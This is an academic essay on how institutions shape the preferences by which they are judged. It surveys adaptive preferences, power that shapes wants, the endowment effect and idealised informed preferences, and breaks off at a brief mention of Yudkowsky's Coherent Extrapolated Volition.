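# What People Would Have Wanted Under Conditions an Institution Did Not Set

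## How can an institution shape the wants it is judged by?

People often judge an institution by how well it gives them what they want. An institution here is any lasting body or set of rules that structures people's options and experience, such as a law, a school, a market, an agency or an online platform. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates outcomes ethically, typically ranks one state of the world above another if it satisfies people's preferences more. Choosing rules, policies or systems by that measure is called preference-based design. Part of its appeal is that the planner can take people as they are and needs no theory of the good life.

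An institution can shape the wants it is judged by because it helps to make people what they are. A school that teaches children to enjoy poetry, for example, produces adults who are glad of the lessons. Economists call a preference endogenous when it depends on the institution or policy being evaluated. This makes evaluation difficult because, as Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) wrote in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, policies that shape preferences "shape the scale by which they are to be evaluated". One possible solution is to find a standard that the institution cannot change, such as what the same people would have wanted under conditions it did not set. Ethics, political theory and economics all face the question of whether such a standard exists and whether anyone could find out what it contains.

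### Preferences, beliefs and options

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. It differs from a belief about what the options are like, but behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart. A commuter might switch from driving to taking the train because the fare fell, in which case her options changed and she may rank everything as she did before. Or she might have learned that the train is quicker than she thought, in which case only a belief changed. Her preference in the strict sense has changed only if she now ranks the train higher while the fare, the journey time and her beliefs about both are the same as before.

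Philosophers draw the same distinction in different terms. The entry on preferences in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* separates "doxastic" change, which a new belief drives, from "valuational" change, in which the person's basic evaluations shift. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and stops when she no longer thinks so, has undergone a doxastic change, since she wanted healthy teeth all along. Such cases give a planner little trouble, because the underlying want stays the same and can still serve as the measure.

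Institutions tend to change people's options, beliefs and preferences together, so an observer needs a way to tell these changes apart. In *Endogenous Preferences*, a survey of how markets and other economic rules affect what people value, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) proposed looking at how people behave outside the institution. If it has changed only their incentives, its effect should vanish when they leave, but if it has changed their preferences, they will carry the new ones into unrelated situations. Bowles defined preferences broadly, including values, habits and addictions as well as tastes, but the test also works for the narrower sense.

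People who move from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars tend to own fewer vehicles than one would expect from their new surroundings. Mattauch and Hepburn interpret this as a learned preference that the movers carry with them. They caution that the studies do not show whether people learn it from a city's streets and railways or from their neighbours. Still, people can hardly learn to live without a car in a place where doing so is impossible.

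Not everyone accepts that preferences in the strict sense change at all. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable underlying preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, could explain addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. Many economists then dropped the subject, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which gives several reasons to resist Stigler and Becker's view. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones. People remember their tastes changing as they grew up, and would find it odd to hear that only their information had changed. Self-restraint, in the sense of curbing an appetite so that one will no longer have it later, makes no sense unless appetites can change. None of this refutes Stigler and Becker outright, since an ingenious modeller can usually find some deeper want that stayed constant. But finding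 one does not help a planner much, because a constant want for "comfort" or "standing" cannot settle the choice between a road and a railway if whichever is built will shape where people look for comfort.

On Bowles's account, people learn their wants mostly without being deliberately taught. They come to like what they meet often, and they conform to those around them. They also bring their opinions into line with what they do, which psychologists call the reduction of dissonance. For example, a factory worker who becomes a foreman fairly soon holds the opinions of other foremen. Bowles compared this process to picking up an accent. He thought deliberate efforts such as advertising and political indoctrination were important too, but where studies existed, the other influences looked at least as powerful. He also admitted that few of the effects he described had enough evidence to convince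 a confirmed sceptic.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks off saying they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster based his essay "Sour grapes" on the fable, for the collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). Utilitarians judge a state of affairs by how much satisfaction it contains, and Elster pointed out that on this view nobody loses anything if someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, since he does not want them. But he does not want them because he cannot have them, so it seems perverse to use his indifference to justify keeping him away.

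Elster called a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to the options a person has, as when someone stops wanting what is out of reach. Every adaptive preference is a problem for whoever controls the options, but many endogenous preferences, meaning those an institution helped form, are not adaptive. If a good teacher awakens a student's taste for poetry, that taste is endogenous to the school, but the student didn't acquire it by giving up on something out of reach.

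Much of Elster's essay distinguishes adaptation from similar processes. Learning differs chiefly in that it persists when a person returns to her original circumstances. Wishful thinking distorts a person's beliefs about the facts, whereas adaptation changes her evaluation of them. (In the French version of the fable, the fox thinks the grapes are green, so strictly his mistake is about the facts.) Someone who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief, or that the top job was never worth having, which is an adapted preference. He may also deliberately set out to enjoy the leisure that the lesser job leaves him. Elster did not object to this last response, which is the Stoic's, because the man chooses it knowingly, whereas adaptation happens without a person's awareness.

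An institution can also shape its members' wants without anyone intending it. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster doubted that rulers can do this on purpose. Subjects' contentment is convenient for rulers, but he argued that it arises because the subjects would find constant frustration unbearable. If he is right, an institution's intentions are a poor guide to whether it shaped its members' wants.

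Circumstances can also make people prefer what they don't have. Elster imagined a person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. A planner who consulted such people would be told in each city that the other was better.

Elster's treatment of the Industrial Revolution is the most important case for judging institutions. Suppose that people in a pre-industrial society, with the wants that society gave them, would choose it over an industrial one. Industrialization happens anyway and gives them new wants. They now prefer their industrial society to the old one, and a still richer society to both. They are frustrated because they want what they do not yet have, but they would not go back. A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say whether the change was an improvement, because people ranked the old society higher before the change and the new one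 higher after it. A utilitarian who believes that satisfaction can be measured and added up can say that the old society was better if the frustration is bad enough to lower the total.

Elster found that second answer unacceptable. He thought that people gain autonomy when their wants stop shrinking to fit their circumstances, and that a small loss of satisfaction does not always outweigh this gain. His view is attractive, but it requires being able to say which wants are autonomous, and Elster conceded that he had no definition. He could list many ways in which wants go wrong, but he was not confident that all the remaining wants were autonomous.

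### Wants that production creates

Some two decades earlier, economists had argued over a version of the same problem in which the institution was the consumer economy. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book on American affluence, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the assumption that more production is always urgent because people always want more goods. He imagined a man whom demons filled each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. However odd these wants were, Galbraith thought there would be every reason to applaud efforts to satisfy them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might reasonably wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

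Galbraith held that rich economies are in the second position, and he described two routes. In the passive one, people see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, so satisfying one household's want creates another's. In the active one, producers pay for advertising whose function is to create new wants; later editions of the chapter give total American spending on advertising in 1987 as about 110 billion dollars. He called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the "dependence effect". He concluded that nobody could assume people are better off when production is higher. *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1998), a late edition of the whole book, also contains the most extreme form of the argument, in which the demand for a substantial part of output would not exist if producers did not contrive it, so that without the contriving this output has zero utility.

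Friedrich Hayek answered this argument in a short 1961 article, which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He accepted the premise and went further, writing that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to desire everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that this makes the learned wants less important. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and a taste for Jane Austen depends entirely on her books existing, and often on a schoolteacher's efforts. If a want were worthless because the thing that satisfies it also created it, all of literature, music and painting would be worthless, and so would most of what public education tries to do.

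Where a want came from does not settle how much it matters. This seems to me to answer the claim about zero utility, however that claim is revised.

Hayek showed that a produced want can be important, but he did not say how to tell which ones are. Someone who defends the novel only by pointing to the pleasure of people whose tastes novels have already shaped is still making the circular argument that worried Galbraith.

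Hayek also distinguished shaping a want from determining it. Each producer tries to make consumers want its goods, but its rivals do the same, and the example of other consumers has more influence than any one producer. The joint result is one element in the environment that shapes taste, and no single producer controls it. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. His defence therefore depends on competition, so it is weaker for schools and town planning than for brands of soap, because a child has one school at a time and a town usually has one street plan.

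### Preferences under stated conditions

Let c be the conditions under which a person's wants take shape, including where she lives, what she uses every day, whom she meets, and what she hears. Then P(c) is the set of preferences she would hold under those conditions. If c is the conditions she has actually lived under, P(c) is her actual preferences. For any other c, P(c) is a set of counterfactual preferences. Elster used much the same device when he wrote of states "inducing" preferences, with one set of preferences for the pre-industrial state and another for the industrial one.

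A counterfactual of this kind is the result of changing c while holding the person and the options she ranks fixed. She must have the same inborn temperament and the same history up to the point where the conditions diverge. If the question is whether she prefers a car district or a rail district, the fares, journey times and house prices in the two descriptions cannot vary with c, or a change in the options will look like a change in her wants. Everything that follows from the new conditions, including her habits and friendships, must be free to vary, because the conditions can act on her only through these effects.

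P(c) therefore differs from what decision theorists call a conditional preference. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes it, a person supposes that a proposition is true, revises her beliefs to match, and works out what she would then prefer. Her evaluation of each fully described possible world stays the same, whereas in P(c) it may change too. A driver who asks herself how she would like living beside a railway applies her present tastes to an imagined place, but ten years of living there might change those tastes.

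### Two districts

Mattauch and Hepburn open their paper with a policy-maker who must design a new urban district and knows that its street layout will affect how people want to travel. The following example borrows her situation but uses invented numbers. A planner can build a district around cars or around rail. The two designs cost the same, and 100 people will live in whichever she builds. Each of them prefers one design or the other.

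| Conditions c | Prefer the car district | Prefer the rail district |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | 55 | 45 |
| After living in the car district | 75 | 25 |
| After living in the rail district | 20 | 80 |

If she builds for cars and asks the 100 residents some years later, 75 will tell her that she chose well. If she builds for rail, 80 will. Most residents would approve of either district once they had lived in it, so their approval cannot show that she picked the better one. She would have chosen cars, by 55 to 45, if she had gone by what people wanted before building, but rail, by 80 to 75, if she had gone by how many would end up preferring the district they got.

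Suppose that nobody is contrary in the way Elster's Londoner in Paris is. Then the table implies that 20 people prefer cars whichever district they live in, 25 prefer rail whichever they live in, and the other 55 come to prefer whatever they get. Those 55 are satisfied either way, so the comparison of 80 with 75 depends only on the 25 and the 20. What the 55 wanted beforehand has no effect on the result, even though the comparison looks like a neutral count.

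Some would find that reasonable, since the 55 will be content. But the same rule would favour any institution that was good enough at making people content with it. A third plan in the invented example could be a district with one bus a day, whose residents gradually lose interest in going anywhere until 90 of them prefer it to the alternatives. This plan beats both of the others when each is judged by the wants it produces, because its residents have stopped wanting what it doesn't provide. Head counts also don't measure how strongly people feel, so 75 people who love their cars may be more satisfied in total than 80 who mildly prefer the train.

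Judging a planner by the wants people had before she built avoids rewarding her for her own influence. But earlier conditions shaped those wants too. If the 55 grew up in suburbs that an earlier planner laid out for cars, the current planner is consulting wants which that plan helped form. Declining to plan does not avoid the problem. Mattauch and Hepburn observed of infrastructure that any choice will shape preferences, and so will the absence of regulation.

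Preferences also affect the estimate of what a policy costs. Economists count the consumption people give up as a cost, valued at what they would pay to keep it. Giving up driving costs less by this measure when people want to drive less, so a policy that shifts preferences towards low-carbon consumption lowers the measured cost of cutting emissions. A forecast that holds today's preferences fixed for fifty years may get that cost badly wrong.

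The planner has to decide which c should serve as the baseline, that is, the conditions under which people's preferences become the standard for judging the district. Finding out P(c) for those conditions is a separate problem. The table lists every number exactly, but she still has to decide which row should count, and in practice that decision wouldn't give her the numbers. A real planner would have a survey from before building and, later, the opinions of people in the one district she built. If she built for cars, she could question a million residents and still not learn the numbers in the row for rail, unless she assumed that people in some other town's rail district resemble what her own residents would have become.

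## What would people want if the institution were absent?

An obvious baseline for the planner of the two districts is what people would want without the institution. That could mean what they wanted before it arrived, what they would want today if it had never arrived, or what they would want today if a particular alternative had taken its place.

Estimates of how much an institution has changed what people want can differ a good deal depending on the comparison used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city taxes sugary drinks. Before the tax, 60 of every 100 residents would choose a sweet drink over water if both were free. Five years later, only 40 would. Over the same years, the figure fell from 60 to 48 in a similar city with no tax, because fashions in food were changing anyway, and from 60 to 42 in a third city that put warning labels on the bottles. If the other two cities are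 a good guide, the number preferring sweet drinks in the first city is 20 per 100 lower than before the tax, 8 lower than it would have been with no tax, and 2 lower than it would have been with labels instead.

P(c) denotes the preferences a person would hold under conditions c. In all three baselines, c includes the same history up to the day the tax begins. For prior wants, c ends on that day. For absence, c continues to the present without the tax, and everything else develops as it would have without it. For a substitute, c continues to the present with labels instead of the tax.

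The great advantage of prior wants is that they can be observed, and once a survey has recorded them, the institution's later actions cannot change the record. But this baseline attributes every later change to the institution, including changes that come with age. It also works badly for institutions that introduce people to something new. In Hayek's example, readers had no wish for novels before novels existed. Five-year-olds likewise have no preferences about learning algebra, so the baseline hardly works at all for schools.

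Imagining the institution absent separates its influence, as people usually mean the word, from what would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe that absence directly, and the description is incomplete until someone says what else would be different, such as how the city would have replaced the money from the tax. Comparing the institution with a specific substitute fills that gap and fits the planner's decision, which is usually between a tax and labels rather than a tax and nothing. But whoever picks the substitute strongly influences the conclusion.

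### Power that works by shaping wants

The fullest attempt to use the institution's absence as a standard comes from the study of power. In the 1950s and 1960s, the political scientist Robert Dahl and his followers studied power by watching who won when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people also keep awkward issues off the agenda, but they still looked for grievances that somebody held. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, whose central essay dates from 1974, argued that power can also stop grievances from forming. People may accept their place because they can imagine no other, or because they think it natural or ordained by God. Treating every lack of complaint as real agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

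Elster doubted that rulers can do this on purpose, but Lukes's argument does not require them to. Lukes accepted that people and organisations can exercise power unconsciously and through inaction, provided they could have acted differently and could have found out the consequences.

Lukes defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He related those interests to what B would want if B could choose under conditions of "relative autonomy" and independently of A's power. So a claim about power includes a claim about P(c), where c is B's situation without A's influence.

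Lukes called this the "relevant counterfactual". To say that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have acted, thought or wanted differently. In an open conflict, the evidence is that B has said what she wants and A has prevailed. If A and B agree, the observer needs other evidence. Lukes held that the observer must justify the expectation that B would have thought or acted differently, and identify how A prevented it.

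His opponents thought nobody could do this. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's followers, pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and that an outsider who picks the important ones will follow his own preferences. Raymond Wolfinger considered a theory which predicts that poor people, left to themselves, would demand a larger share of the wealth. If they make no such demand, either someone is exercising power over them or the theory is wrong, and their silence is equally good evidence for both. Lukes replied, correctly, that the difficulty of showing power is no reason to conclude that there is none. But this doesn't answer Wolfinger, who needed evidence of what poor people would demand if left to themselves that did not come from the theory itself.

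Simple subtraction can also miss a real influence. Lukes imagined A and another party acting on B at once, each able to change B's course alone. If only one of them had stayed away, B would have done the same thing. Suppose a church and a school each teach a child to defer to her elders, and either would have been enough. An observer who removes them one at a time will find that neither had any effect. Lukes therefore allowed the counterfactual to remove A "together with any other sufficient conditions". This repairs the definition, but the observer then has to know about the school before testing the church's influence.

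### Two steel towns

Lukes's main evidence came from a 1971 book by Matthew Crenson, who wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962.

East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted on air pollution. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the town and supported its prosperity. According to Crenson, US Steel kept the issue from coming up for years without doing anything, because people anticipated how the company might react. One campaigner recalled that its executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then take no position. He thought an open fight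 would have helped. Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power.

This is the independent evidence needed to answer Wolfinger's objection. Lukes could point to similar people nearby who had lived under different conditions and had demanded cleaner air, so he did not have to rely on a theory of what the people of Gary would have wanted. The mechanism was visible too. He also thought the case unusually easy, since hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not be poisoned.

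The comparison is weaker than it first looks. Lukes noted that most of Crenson's correlations across the 51 cities were low, between 0.20 and 0.40, with the highest at 0.61. The two towns differed in their party organisations as well as their employers. More importantly for a standard based on wants, Crenson measured whether an issue reached politics, which does not show what people wanted. A steelworker in Gary may have wanted clean air just as much as one in East Chicago but had more to fear from annoying the only large employer. In that case US Steel changed his options, or his beliefs about them, but not his preference. Lukes's claim about what the citizens would prefer also assumed that they could have clean air without losing their jobs.

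East Chicago also had steelworks, but they belonged to several owners. The comparison therefore suggests how people in Gary might have behaved if several companies had shared the power that one company held. It doesn't show what people want without a steel industry.

### What people do when control relaxes

Few institutions have a comparable neighbour, so Lukes also looked at what people do when control over them weakens. He took the idea from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist. Gramsci wrote in prison that a subordinate group may profess a view of the world borrowed from another group while its actions show a different one "occasionally and in flashes". Lukes was not sure that a social group has a single view of its own, but he thought observers could learn a lot from abnormal times, when the usual apparatus of power is weak or missing. Gramsci's example was the Church, which suffered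 enormous losses when the French Revolution broke its contact with the faithful. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted in 1968, when their government relaxed its control.

This evidence comes from people who lived under an institution and then lost it, and they may want different things than if they had never lived under it. This can bias the evidence in either direction. Habits learned under an institution can outlast it, as with Bowles's test for learned preferences, and people who keep them will look more content with the institution than they would have been without its influence. But new pressures usually follow an institution's collapse. The French revolutionaries also pressured churchgoers, so an empty church in 1794 is poor evidence of what its parishioners would have believed if left alone.

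Lukes also looked for evidence in ordinary times, by asking whether people at the bottom of a hierarchy take chances to leave it. The Indian caste system was his hardest case, because many observers took it for a real consensus around different values. He cited the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who described how low castes rose over a generation or two by adopting the diet and rituals of Brahmins, although the rules forbade it in theory. A critic could answer that people who try to rise within a hierarchy have accepted it. Lukes thought the gap between the official rules and actual behaviour was still some evidence, but he put more weight on two other kinds. One researcher found that after universal suffrage was introduced, the cohesion of caste groups in a village declined over five successive council elections. And at various times large numbers of Untouchables, whom the system ranked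 lowest, had converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality.

The conversions are strong evidence that many people did not want the position the system gave them. They are weaker evidence about those who stayed, since some may have lacked the chance to leave and others may have been content. Lukes wrote that such evidence can support a counterfactual but "will never be conclusive", and he expected cases in which people genuinely share some parts of a value system but not others.

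### Removing one power leaves the others

If A stops influencing B, B may still be under the influence of C. A wife who escapes her husband's control, for example, may say what her employer or her priest would like to hear. Ted Benton made this objection to Lukes in 1981, and also asked how anyone would know when enough of A's power had gone for B's choices to count. The natural response to the objection is to remove C's influence as well, and then that of whoever comes next. Alan Bradshaw, who had published a critique of Lukes in 1976, wrote that this brings the observer ever closer to "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena". A person whom no parent, teacher or friend had ever influenced would have few wants, and no particular authority to judge a school or a tax.

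So the subtraction has to stop somewhere, but the method gives no reason to stop at one place rather than another. Benton also asked why conditions of relative autonomy should have a special status among all the conditions one could imagine. The observer chooses those conditions, so, he argued, she ends up assigning interests to B, even if she sincerely says that B is the judge. He also doubted that it makes sense to speak of the same person after imagining a radically different upbringing.

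In later chapters of *Power*, Lukes no longer thought there was one canonical set of real interests. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on the investigator's question and framework, both of which she has to justify. Someone explaining why workers compromise with employers may count material interests, while someone else may count the basic capabilities that existing arrangements deny to people. Lukes still insisted that we need some standpoint outside a person's present beliefs and desires, because without one nobody could say that power had shaped them.

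Lukes also continued to think that evidence could help. He cited the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing traditions of deference. He found this compelling, provided one could show that no third source of pressure was acting on the women. The proviso concedes Benton's point about C but makes it a question to investigate case by case. An observer can ask who funded the groups, what the organisers said, and whether women who disagreed felt free to say so.

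A historian can reasonably let real interests depend on the purpose of her investigation, because she can state her question and answer it. This dependence is harder to accept when judging an institution, because two judges with different frameworks can look at the same residents and reach opposite verdicts.

Another disagreement is about what to remove. Lukes and Hayward (2012) debate this in *nobody to shoot*. Lukes held that power belongs to agents, whether individuals or groups, whom one can reasonably hold responsible for limiting other people's freedom. Hayward replied that so-called structural constraints also have social origins, and that people can often change them. In Gary, Lukes's view implies removing what US Steel did and failed to do, while Hayward's might imply removing the whole town's dependence on one employer. Lukes's view makes it clearer what to remove. But many institutions,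 such as property law or an old street plan, consist largely of rules that nobody in particular now controls, and judging those requires something closer to Hayward's view.

Lukes still held his view about agents in 2025, when he wrote a new preface that the magazine Circus Bazaar published. But he warned in it that looking for hidden power can lead to facile claims of responsibility and, at the extreme, to conspiracy theories.

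### Who owns the marsh?

So far the difficulty has been deciding which influences to remove. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when the influence is law, there may be no preferences to find once it is removed. *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein, 1993) starts from the fact that the law has to give each entitlement, meaning a right to use or control something, to one party or another. Sunstein wrote that the only system without such an initial allocation is anarchy. If a factory makes smoke, either it may do so or its neighbours may stop it. A state that stays out of the dispute has still decided in the factory's favour, because the smoke will continue and the state will protect the factory from neighbours who try to shut it down by force.

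The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that what people want depends partly on how the law allocates rights. Giving a right to A often makes A value it more than she would have if B had received it, and makes B value it less. The economist Ronald Coase had treated preferences as fixed when he argued that, if bargaining costs nothing, a resource ends up in the same use whichever party starts with the right to it, because the party who values it more will either keep it or buy it. If preferences are not fixed, a government cannot simply find out what people want and supply it, because its own allocation has influenced what they want. Sunstein saw no way to identify the preferences that would exist without law.

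Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, reported a survey in which hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the destruction of a duck habitat, but would demand $1,044 to accept it. Suppose that draining the marsh is worth $600 per hunter to a developer. Bargaining would then leave the right to the marsh with whichever side the law first gave it to. If the hunters hold the right, the developer can't afford to buy them out, and the habitat survives. If he holds it, the hunters won't pay enough to stop him from draining the marsh.

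Answers to hypothetical questions are not always reliable, so Knetsch ran experiments with real goods. He gave coffee mugs to 76 students in one class, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap each mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Another 87 students began with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third group of 55 began with neither and chose between the two. To swap, students only had to hold up a piece of paper.

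| Starting position | Preferred the mug | Preferred the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Given the mug | 89% | 11% |
| Given the chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Given neither | 56% | 44% |

If the groups were alike, and nobody wanted an item only when they did not have it, these figures imply that about 10% of students preferred the mug wherever they started and about 11% preferred the chocolate. The other 79% preferred whatever they had been holding for a few minutes. In a second test, students valued small chocolate bars at about $1.83 each on average if they began with the bars, and at about $0.90 if they began with money. Economists call this pattern the endowment effect.

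People's preferences may not have changed. Knetsch explained the choices by saying that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and a student could have that attitude all her life. It would lead her to choose differently depending on whether she started with a mug, because giving one up is a loss and acquiring one is a gain. But a government that needs to rank clean air against cheap steel would still have no ranking that holds from every starting point.

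Knetsch's third group looks like the neutral baseline that Sunstein said was missing. These students owned neither item, and 56% chose the mug. This seems a good answer for mugs. Smoke has no equivalent group, because a town's residents live with some rule about the factory from the day it opens. A pollster could ask newcomers to choose between clean air and cheap steel as though nobody yet had a right to either, but the newcomers would bring expectations from where they lived before.

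Researchers have also challenged the experimental evidence. In work from 2005 and 2007, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler changed the procedures of such experiments, and the endowment effect disappeared. Procedure might matter because a student who receives a mug from an experimenter may take it as a hint that the mug is the better item, or may think it rude to hand back a present. Klass and Zeiler, in *Against Endowment Theory*, concluded that mere ownership does not affect people's willingness to trade, and that legal scholars should stop using the theory to predict how legal entitlements will affect valuations.

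If they are right, Sunstein loses his most striking evidence. His point that law must allocate rights to someone still stands, but if the allocation has no effect on what people want, using it as a baseline does no harm, since they would want the same things under any other. The importance of the lack of neutrality depends on the size of the effect, and experiments on students who held a mug for a few minutes are weak evidence about people who have lived under a property system for decades. The hints that spoil the laboratory result may also be part of how law works. Sunstein thought the initial allocation creates and legitimates shared ideas about who is entitled to what. If people take a legal right as a sign of what is proper, as a student might take the mug as a sign of what is good, law could shape valuations even if ownership alone does not.

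Even if Sunstein is right about all of this, a baseline can favour some people and still be unaffected by the institution being judged. Suppose a city judges its new recycling rule by what residents wanted under the property law of ten years ago. That law favoured some people over others, so those wants were not neutral, but the recycling rule could not have shaped them. Sunstein's argument is most damaging when the institution being judged is the law as a whole, because then no legal rules remain to serve as the background.

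### Some institutions are easier to remove than others

The absence of one tax or online platform is fairly easy to imagine. Most adults remember life before a recent platform, other people still live without it, and if it closed tomorrow, its users would keep their families, jobs and language. But someone still has to decide what the world without it would be like. When one person leaves a platform, her friends are still on it, but if it had never existed, they would be meeting somewhere else. Its users might also have joined a similar rival. A feed that picks items at random could stand in for the platform's absence, but somebody designed that condition too.

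It is harder to say what people would want without schooling, because a child who is not at school might be at home with a parent, at work in a field, or out with other children, and she would learn to want different things in each place. Property law is harder still, because people would use land even if nobody owned it. They might share it by custom, or the strongest might take it, and either arrangement would shape wants at least as much as ownership does. The question is hardly worth asking about language, because a person with no language could neither form most of the wants in question nor report them. One can sensibly ask what an English speaker would have wanted if she had grown up speaking Hindi, but that replaces one language with another instead of removing language.

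The more of life an institution organises, the less definite "without it" is, and the more the judge has to specify what would be there instead. She can leave most of this vague for a small tax without changing the answer much, but for schooling or property the answer depends almost entirely on how she describes the alternative.

### People who would not have existed

An institution that lasts long enough also affects who is born. US Steel built Gary, and people came there for the work. Imagine a woman whose parents moved to the town from different states, met at a dance for steelworkers, and had her in 1930. If the company had never existed, her parents would almost certainly not have met, and she would not have been born to want anything. Even couples who would have met anyway would have had their children at different times, and a child conceived a month later comes from a different egg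 and sperm and so is a different person.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a closely related puzzle famous as the non-identity problem, which concerns whether a policy can harm people who owe their existence to it. Counterfactual preferences face a problem before any question of harm arises. P(c) holds the person fixed until conditions diverge. If they diverge before she was conceived, there is no person to hold fixed, so P(c) is undefined for her. This goes beyond Benton's doubt about whether someone with a radically different upbringing would be the same person, because here nobody exists to have a different upbringing.

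This hardly matters for a ten-year-old platform, because its adult users were all alive before it began. It affects nearly everyone when the institution is a century-old school system, and everyone alive when it is property law.

One response is to consult only those who would have existed either way. This includes most people when the institution is young, but only the oldest residents as it ages, and eventually nobody. Another is to compare populations instead of individuals, and ask what people in a town with a similar mix of temperaments would want if the town had never had the institution. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago takes this approach. The question is sensible and evidence can help answer it, but the standard is then what other people want, and a resident of Gary could reasonably ask why their wants should decide how well her own town has treated her.

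The remaining option is to let the conditions diverge later. Someone judging the century-old school system could ask what today's pupils would want if they had moved to another system at age five. They would be the same children, so their counterfactual wants exist in principle. But the parents who raised them until then went to the old schools, so whatever those schools taught the parents to want for their children is still part of the baseline.

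## What would people want if they were informed and free to reflect?

One way to judge an institution is to leave people's histories as they are, including the institution's part in them, and ask what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better or could discuss the matter freely. Philosophers call this idealisation.

Under idealisation, the conditions c would include a Gary steelworker's whole life in the company town. They would also include a later period in which he learned what the smoke was doing to his lungs and what cleaning it up would cost, and talked this over without fearing for his job. He would still have the same parents and childhood, so the problem of people who would never have been born does not arise. No one has to describe a world without schools or property, either. But c would still include whatever the town had already done to his wants.

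### Correcting mistakes

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to judge people's good by their own preferences without being bound by their errors. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, published in the same 1982 collection as Elster's essay, he distinguished the preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her "true preferences". Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally.

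In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi explains that a man with pneumonia may ask for drug B because he wrongly thinks it works better than drug A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. He wants to get well either way, so only his belief about the drugs has to change. Harsanyi also sets aside preferences he calls spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a fashionable taste that someone has pretended to have until he believes in it. Setting these aside goes beyond correcting false beliefs, since telling a compulsive washer that his hands are clean rarely cures him.

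In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person does more than hold accurate beliefs. She repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts, and nobody may sway her with praise, rewards or personal prestige. Brandt wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic, so that critics could not introduce their own values. Parents, teachers and the media can give a child an aversion that experience of the thing itself would never have produced, and Brandt expected many such aversions to fade under this treatment.

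Peter Railton (1986) made the better-informed self an adviser to the actual self. He held that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and would find milk hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton tied the advice to Lonnie's own motivations because he thought an account of someone's good would be intolerably alienating if it did not engage that person.

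### Reflecting with other people

These accounts could all apply to someone thinking alone. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas thought that people work out what they need through a shared language and shared traditions, so in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) he asked about a whole society. He asked how its members would have interpreted their needs, collectively and bindingly, if they had settled their arrangements through free discussion, with adequate knowledge of their society's limits. He also asked which rules they would then have accepted as justified. In such a discussion, anyone may take part and challenge any claim, and only the better argument should carry weight. Habermas wanted to compare the answer with a society's actual rules to find shared interests that existing power keeps its members from expressing.

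Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguished two meanings of people's "real interests": the interests they would have with perfect knowledge, and the interests they would form in good conditions. He discussed the Ik of Uganda, who an anthropologist said had lost almost all concern for one another during a famine. A starving man may understand his situation perfectly and still want things he would never have come to want with enough to eat. Geuss argued that knowledge and good conditions ultimately go together, because people who have never been free to try out or discuss alternatives cannot know what they would think of them.

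The most elaborate formulation comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who needed a goal for a future superintelligent machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. A very powerful machine that took requests literally would be as dangerous as a genie, so Yudkowsky wanted it to act on what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

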